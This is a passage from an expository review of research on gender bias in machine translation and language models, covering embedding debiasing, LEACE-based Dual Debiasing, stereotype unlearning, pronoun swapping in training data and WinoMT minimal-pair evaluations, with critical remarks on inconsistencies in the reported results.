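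The authors pooled their results before testing. They report p-values of 0.0000003 for Hard-Debiasing and 0.00001 for INLP, but no separate value for LEACE. By embedding table, the p-values were 0.0000000005 for the encoder input, 0.016 for the decoder input and 0.014 for the decoder output. The lowest p-value is for the encoder input, where the three methods average 45.4%, compared with the original 48.1%, so the test presumably detected a loss there.

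The p-value for INLP is hard to explain. INLP's three averages in the first table combine to 48.0%, almost the same as the original model. Pooling exactly those runs would give a net change of only about 20 sentences in more than 14,000, far too few for such a small p-value. The authors must have pooled the results in some other way, which the paper does not describe.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The German gain is 3.7 points in the text but 4.2 in the table. The best scores for the three languages average 50.5% in one results table, while INLP at the decoder output averages 50.7% in the other. This is impossible if both tables summarise the same runs, because the average of the best scores can't be lower than the average for any one setting. Combining the tables, for instance to estimate what LEACE achieved in Russian, would therefore be unreliable.

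A larger gap is that Iluz and colleagues reported no measure of intrinsic bias alongside the translation scores, such as how well a classifier could still detect gender in the edited tables or how much closer "nurse" and "doctor" had become. Their results show that the same method can help in one table and do harm in another, so a method's success on word vectors does not guarantee better translations. But the researchers did not measure how closely intrinsic and extrinsic bias are related.

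The results also focus on anti-stereotypical sentences. An edit that made the German model write "Ärztin" (female doctor) more often, regardless of the pronoun, would raise the anti-stereotypical score because the model would get more female doctors right. The model would also get more male doctors wrong, but that score doesn't include them. WinoMT's pro-stereotypical sentences would show these errors, and *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) reports OPUS-MT's accuracy on both sets.

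Debiasing can have such side effects. In one example from *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, it raised the number of feminine Ukrainian translations of an anti-stereotypical sentence from 72 out of 128 to all 128. But the debiased model also used the feminine every time in a sentence that left the person's gender open. In the 2023 intervention by Iluz and colleagues, adding tokens raised German gender accuracy on the whole of WinoMT from 62.2% to 67.8% and nearly eliminated the gap between men and women. However, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences grew from 12.5 to 21.7 points.

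Iluz and colleagues tested one translation system and a small part of the possible settings, and warn that specific results, such as the best choice of words, may not hold elsewhere. They did not examine how well the model works out whom a pronoun refers to. The choice of gender pairs may also matter, and they suggest studying it in both the source and the target language. They write that their findings "do not suggest the 'correct' approach" to bias in machine translation, and regard the list of things to consider as their main contribution.

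## Other tests of whether changes to a model reduce bias in use

Iluz and colleagues showed that editing word vectors can change translations, but they did not measure how closely intrinsic and extrinsic bias are related. Several studies up to 2022 found a weak or unreliable link between the two, while two more recent studies found a stronger one in large language models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and which part of the model they changed.

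### Studies from 2019 to 2022

Joel Escudé Font and Marta Costa-jussà tested debiased word vectors in English–Spanish translation in 2019. They used the vectors when training a model, whereas Iluz and colleagues edited one that was already trained. Translation quality rose by up to one BLEU point, and the system treated men and women more equally in test sentences about occupations.

In 2021 Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained hundreds of models on word vectors, for tasks such as coreference resolution and hate speech detection, and found that their intrinsic measure, WEAT, did not reliably predict bias on the tasks. WEAT compares how close two groups of words (for example, male and female names) are to two other groups (for example, career and family words).

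Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2022) did the reverse, reducing a model's bias on a task and then measuring how its internal vectors changed. How the two were related depended on the task and on how they measured bias in the vectors. How easily a classifier could recover gender from the vectors was a better guide to bias on the task than WEAT was.

### Bias that persists under prompting

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used the same measure for intrinsic and extrinsic bias, because a weak correlation between two different measures may only reflect the difference between the measures. They tested four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the WinoBias sentences. For intrinsic bias, they checked which of the two occupations the model rated as the more probable continuation. For extrinsic bias, they asked the same model a multiple-choice question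 about whom the pronoun meant, sometimes with a few worked examples. In both cases, the bias for an occupation was how often the model chose it in sentences with a male pronoun minus how often the model chose it in sentences with a female pronoun.

Across 40 occupations, the two biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, but they could still differ in size. On sentences where grammar alone determines the answer, Llama 3 8B's intrinsic accuracy was 94.4% in stereotypical cases and 66.8% in anti-stereotypical ones. With a multiple-choice prompt and no examples, its accuracy was 98.4% and 91.5%. The gap shrank from 27.7 points to 6.9, yet the correlation was 0.98 because the same occupations still leaned male or female.

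Prompts meant to reduce bias worked inconsistently. The best existing method, which first replaces some terms with neutral placeholders, lowered the average bias of Llama 3 8B from about 28% to 5.7% and the correlation to 0.69. The correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon.

These results are less relevant to word vectors than the word "intrinsic" suggests, because Sivakumar and colleagues did not examine the vectors. Both of their measurements record how the same unchanged model responds to the same sentences, so strong agreement between them is not very surprising. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and their study does not show that removing gender from a model's vectors would reduce its bias under prompting.

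### Unlearning stereotypes before making decisions

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested cause and effect more directly. They retrained three language models to be less stereotyped, then used them to make predictions about people. The retraining used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with the possible answers "women" and "men". It minimised

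L = −λ₁L_unlearn + λ₂L_learn + λ₃L_gap + λ₄L_norm.

L_unlearn is high when the model gives the stereotypical answer a low probability. Because L_unlearn has a minus sign, training makes that answer less likely. L_learn is high when the model gives the anti-stereotypical answer a low probability. L_gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities, and L_norm penalises changes in how the model responds to neutral prompts. The λs are positive weights.

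Without the gap term, Gemma gave the anti-stereotypical answer with a probability of almost 1, which only reversed the stereotype. With the term, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma, from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi-3.

Arzaghi and colleagues then turned rows from three tabular datasets, on income, employment and credit, into text and trained the models to classify them. For each dataset, they compared men and women on the model's accuracy, its rate of positive predictions and its error rates. Across three models, 23 of the 27 comparisons improved. When they instead left the language model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its vectors, 24 of 27 improved, by the figures in their results table. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

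However, most of the improvements were small compared with the change in intrinsic bias. In Llama 3.1, the intrinsic gap fell by almost 90%, but when the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. Some of that difference presumably reflects real income differences in the data, which an accurate classifier will reproduce. On the credit dataset, the same model became less fair on two of the three measures. For example, the difference in positive predictions rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

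Differences in design partly explain why these results look better than the older ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured distances between word vectors, then trained separate models that could learn stereotypes from their own training data. Arzaghi and colleagues retrained the whole model and measured the probabilities of its answers, which are much closer to what it does on a task. The 2024 translation study falls in between, because it used a complete, trained model but edited only the embedding tables.

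### Keeping factual gender in translation

Equal probabilities for "women" and "men" are a sensible goal for the loan question but can be wrong in translation. If an English sentence refers to a doctor as "her", a German translation should strongly favour "die Ärztin".

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, therefore distinguish between factual and stereotypical gender. Factual gender is what the text establishes, through a pronoun or a word like "king". Stereotypical gender is what a word like "salesperson" merely suggests. Their method tries to remove the stereotypes and keep the facts. They applied it to ALMA-R, a translation model with 13 billion parameters based on Llama 2, and edited its inner layers, which Iluz and colleagues had left for later work. For German, it works as follows:

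1. Give the model prompts that ask it to translate a sentence such as "The salesperson is busy", where the next word will be "Der" or "Die". Use 219 professions that have a stereotype but no factual gender, and record vectors inside 11 of the model's middle and upper layers.
2. Do the same with 13 pairs of words that have a factual gender, such as "king" and "queen".
3. Work out how strongly each direction in these vectors is associated with stereotypical and with factual gender.
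4. Use LEACE to remove the directions associated with stereotypes, but spare those that are associated much more strongly with factual gender.
5. Build the removal into the model's weights.

The last step replaces a layer's weight matrix S with

S_new = (I − W⁺P̃W)S.

The part in brackets is LEACE's projection, except that P̃ covers only the directions chosen for removal. A threshold t determines which directions to spare. At t = 0.05, a direction survives only if its association with stereotypes is less than a twentieth of its association with factual gender. At t = 1, it survives whenever the factual association is the stronger one. (One sentence in the paper states the rule the other way round, but the figures and results fit this version.)

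No threshold would be necessary if LEACE left the covariance with factual gender unchanged. Limisiewicz and colleagues state a theorem that it does so if stereotypical and factual gender lie in directions at right angles to each other and are independent given the vector. They consider this unlikely in a real model, and their measurements support this view. In one layer of Llama 2, the edit with t = 0.05, which was designed to keep factual gender, removed 712 directions and spared 12. It eliminated 99.6% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender.

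The table shows the effects on translation from English. Both gaps are differences in F1 score on WinoMT, which accounts for missed and wrongly used gender forms. The quality measure, chrF, compares short sequences of characters in the machine translation with those in a human translation.

| Model | German: stereotype gap | German: male–female gap | German: chrF | Czech: stereotype gap | Czech: male–female gap | Czech: chrF |
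|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ALMA-R | 30.5 | 3.7 | 58.1 | 26.3 | 2.1 | 53.8 |
| LEACE, nothing spared | 20.5 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 21.6 | 17.7 | 50.1 |
| t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 54.8 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 49.9 |
| t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 50.4 |

With t = 0.05, the stereotype gap fell by about a quarter in German and a third in Czech. Sparing some directions clearly helped in German, where the male–female gap stayed small instead of rising to 10.0. In Czech, the edited model became much better at translating references to men than to women. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that their Czech prompts were worse than their German ones. Translation quality also fell by more than three chrF points in both languages, but hardly at all when translating into English, which rarely marks gender.

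The authors recommend the higher threshold as a remedy for the male–female gap. It reduced the gap in Czech, though not to the original level. In German, the gap was −10.1, so the model did better on women than on men, and the imbalance was larger than before the edit.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because another table gives the German stereotype gap as 14.4 for what appears to be the same setting with t = 0.05. The paper also reports only gaps for these tests, so a smaller gap could mean that the model does better on anti-stereotypical sentences or that it does worse on stereotypical ones.

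The Russian results show why one gap is not enough to judge whether a change reduces bias. Limisiewicz and colleagues had no Russian prompts, so they edited the model with prompts in other languages. With English, German and Czech prompts together, the Russian stereotype gap fell from 10.2 to 1.3, but the male–female gap rose from 25.7 to 33.4. A model that treats nearly everyone as male, whatever their profession, will also have a small stereotype gap.

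The edits also reduced the stereotype gap on BUG, a collection of naturally occurring sentences. With t = 0.05, the gap fell from 7.8 to 4.4 in German and from 11.7 to 4.5 in Czech, so the benefit extends beyond WinoMT's artificial sentences.

Removing one kind of information while keeping a related kind is also difficult outside language. He and colleagues tested LEACE on vectors that represent chest X-rays, trying to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung readable. Tubes are much more common in patients with that diagnosis. After LEACE, an attack using the vectors predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, so the removal appeared to have worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed who had a tube. An overall test of gender removal could be misleading in the same way. The researchers' alternative,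 which they did not test on text, removes differences only within each diagnosis group, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

### Changing the training text

Elazar has since helped test a different kind of intervention, changing the text a model learns from. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Researchers can therefore go back to an early version, change the next portion of text and repeat that part of the training. The other two authors are Hila Gonen, who also worked on INLP, and Noah Smith, who worked on WinoMT.

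The researchers first looked for pairs of WinoBias sentences in which the model identified the right person when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, but not when the pronoun went against it. They then found training documents that mentioned the professions in those sentences and swapped the pronouns. For mostly male professions, for instance, they changed male pronouns to female ones. The swaps affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents, but less than 1% of the tokens.

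Nadkarni and colleagues repeated 500 training steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They ran each version three times and compared it with repeated training on the original text, because even identical training runs gave slightly different results. Swapping pronouns reduced bias in both models, for both male and female stereotypes. The smaller model was initially more biased and improved more.

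This is good evidence that the training text contributes to the bias, because the pronouns were the only deliberate difference between the runs. However, the test used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs per condition and covered only a short, early stretch of training. The researchers did not test translation, and the experiment does not show whether INLP would work if applied during training.

The method also does not distinguish factual from stereotypical gender. It swaps pronouns in any document that mentions the profession, even if they refer to someone else. A biography of a male carpenter would therefore call him "she". Such errors may be harmless in a small share of the text, but the experiment did not test whether the model became worse at using pronouns as evidence.

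### Translation models in 2026

Many newer translation systems are decoder-only language models, which have no separate encoder and process the English sentence and their own translation as one continuous text. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models handle gender better than the older encoder–decoder design. They compared three decoder-only models, each with 7 billion parameters, on translation from English to Italian. Llama 2 is a general language model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions.

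Besides the usual WinoMT scores, they used minimal-pair accuracy, which Manna and other colleagues had introduced in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ only in the pronoun:

- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books."
- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because he knows a lot about books."

The model gets credit for a pair only if it writes "la bibliotecaria" for the woman and "il bibliotecario" for the man. A system that always follows the stereotype or makes everybody male gets only one of the two right and scores zero. Minimal-pair accuracy is therefore a much better test of whether the pronoun makes a difference than accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences. It is still imperfect, since a system that chose genders at random would get a quarter of the pairs right.

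| Model | Design | Accuracy on all of WinoMT (%) | Accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences (%) | Minimal-pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | Encoder–decoder | 42.6 | 34.2 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | Encoder–decoder | 57.0 | 47.3 | 30.2 |
| mBART | Encoder–decoder | 60.9 | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | Decoder-only | 48.9 | 40.1 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | Decoder-only | 47.4 | 36.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | Decoder-only | 58.6 | 49.7 | 36.7 |

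The best decoder-only model did slightly worse than mBART on all three measures, so the newer design brought no general advantage. OPUS-MT got 34.2% of the anti-stereotypical sentences right, but in most of these cases it got the matching stereotypical sentence wrong. Iluz and colleagues used the same family of models for other languages. Minimal-pair accuracy would have shown whether their edits made the models follow the pronoun more often or just use more feminine forms.

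Manna and colleagues also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to see which gender the models use when the sentence gives no clue. Where the scoring program could identify a gender, Llama 2 used masculine forms 85.3% of the time and TowerInstruct 75.2%. Training on instructions thus weakened the preference for masculine forms. It also greatly improved minimal-pair accuracy. Accuracy for women rose from 22.6% to 52.0%, but accuracy for men fell from 78.4% to 72.9%.

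The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to one token when it processes another. In one part of Llama 2, the average attention to "she" or "her" while the model wrote the profession was 0.11. In TowerBase it was 0.17, but minimal-pair accuracy was no higher. Only TowerInstruct, at 0.19, used the pronoun much more successfully. An internal change that looks helpful may therefore have no visible effect on translations, although attention is only a rough indication of what influences a model's output.

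These results cover one language pair and models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so they do not show how well the strongest current systems handle gender. The scoring program found no gender in 9% to 13% of the decoder-only models' translations and counted these as errors. Manna and colleagues give one example from ChatGPT, a more widely used system, which in September 2025 translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" with the feminine "la governante".
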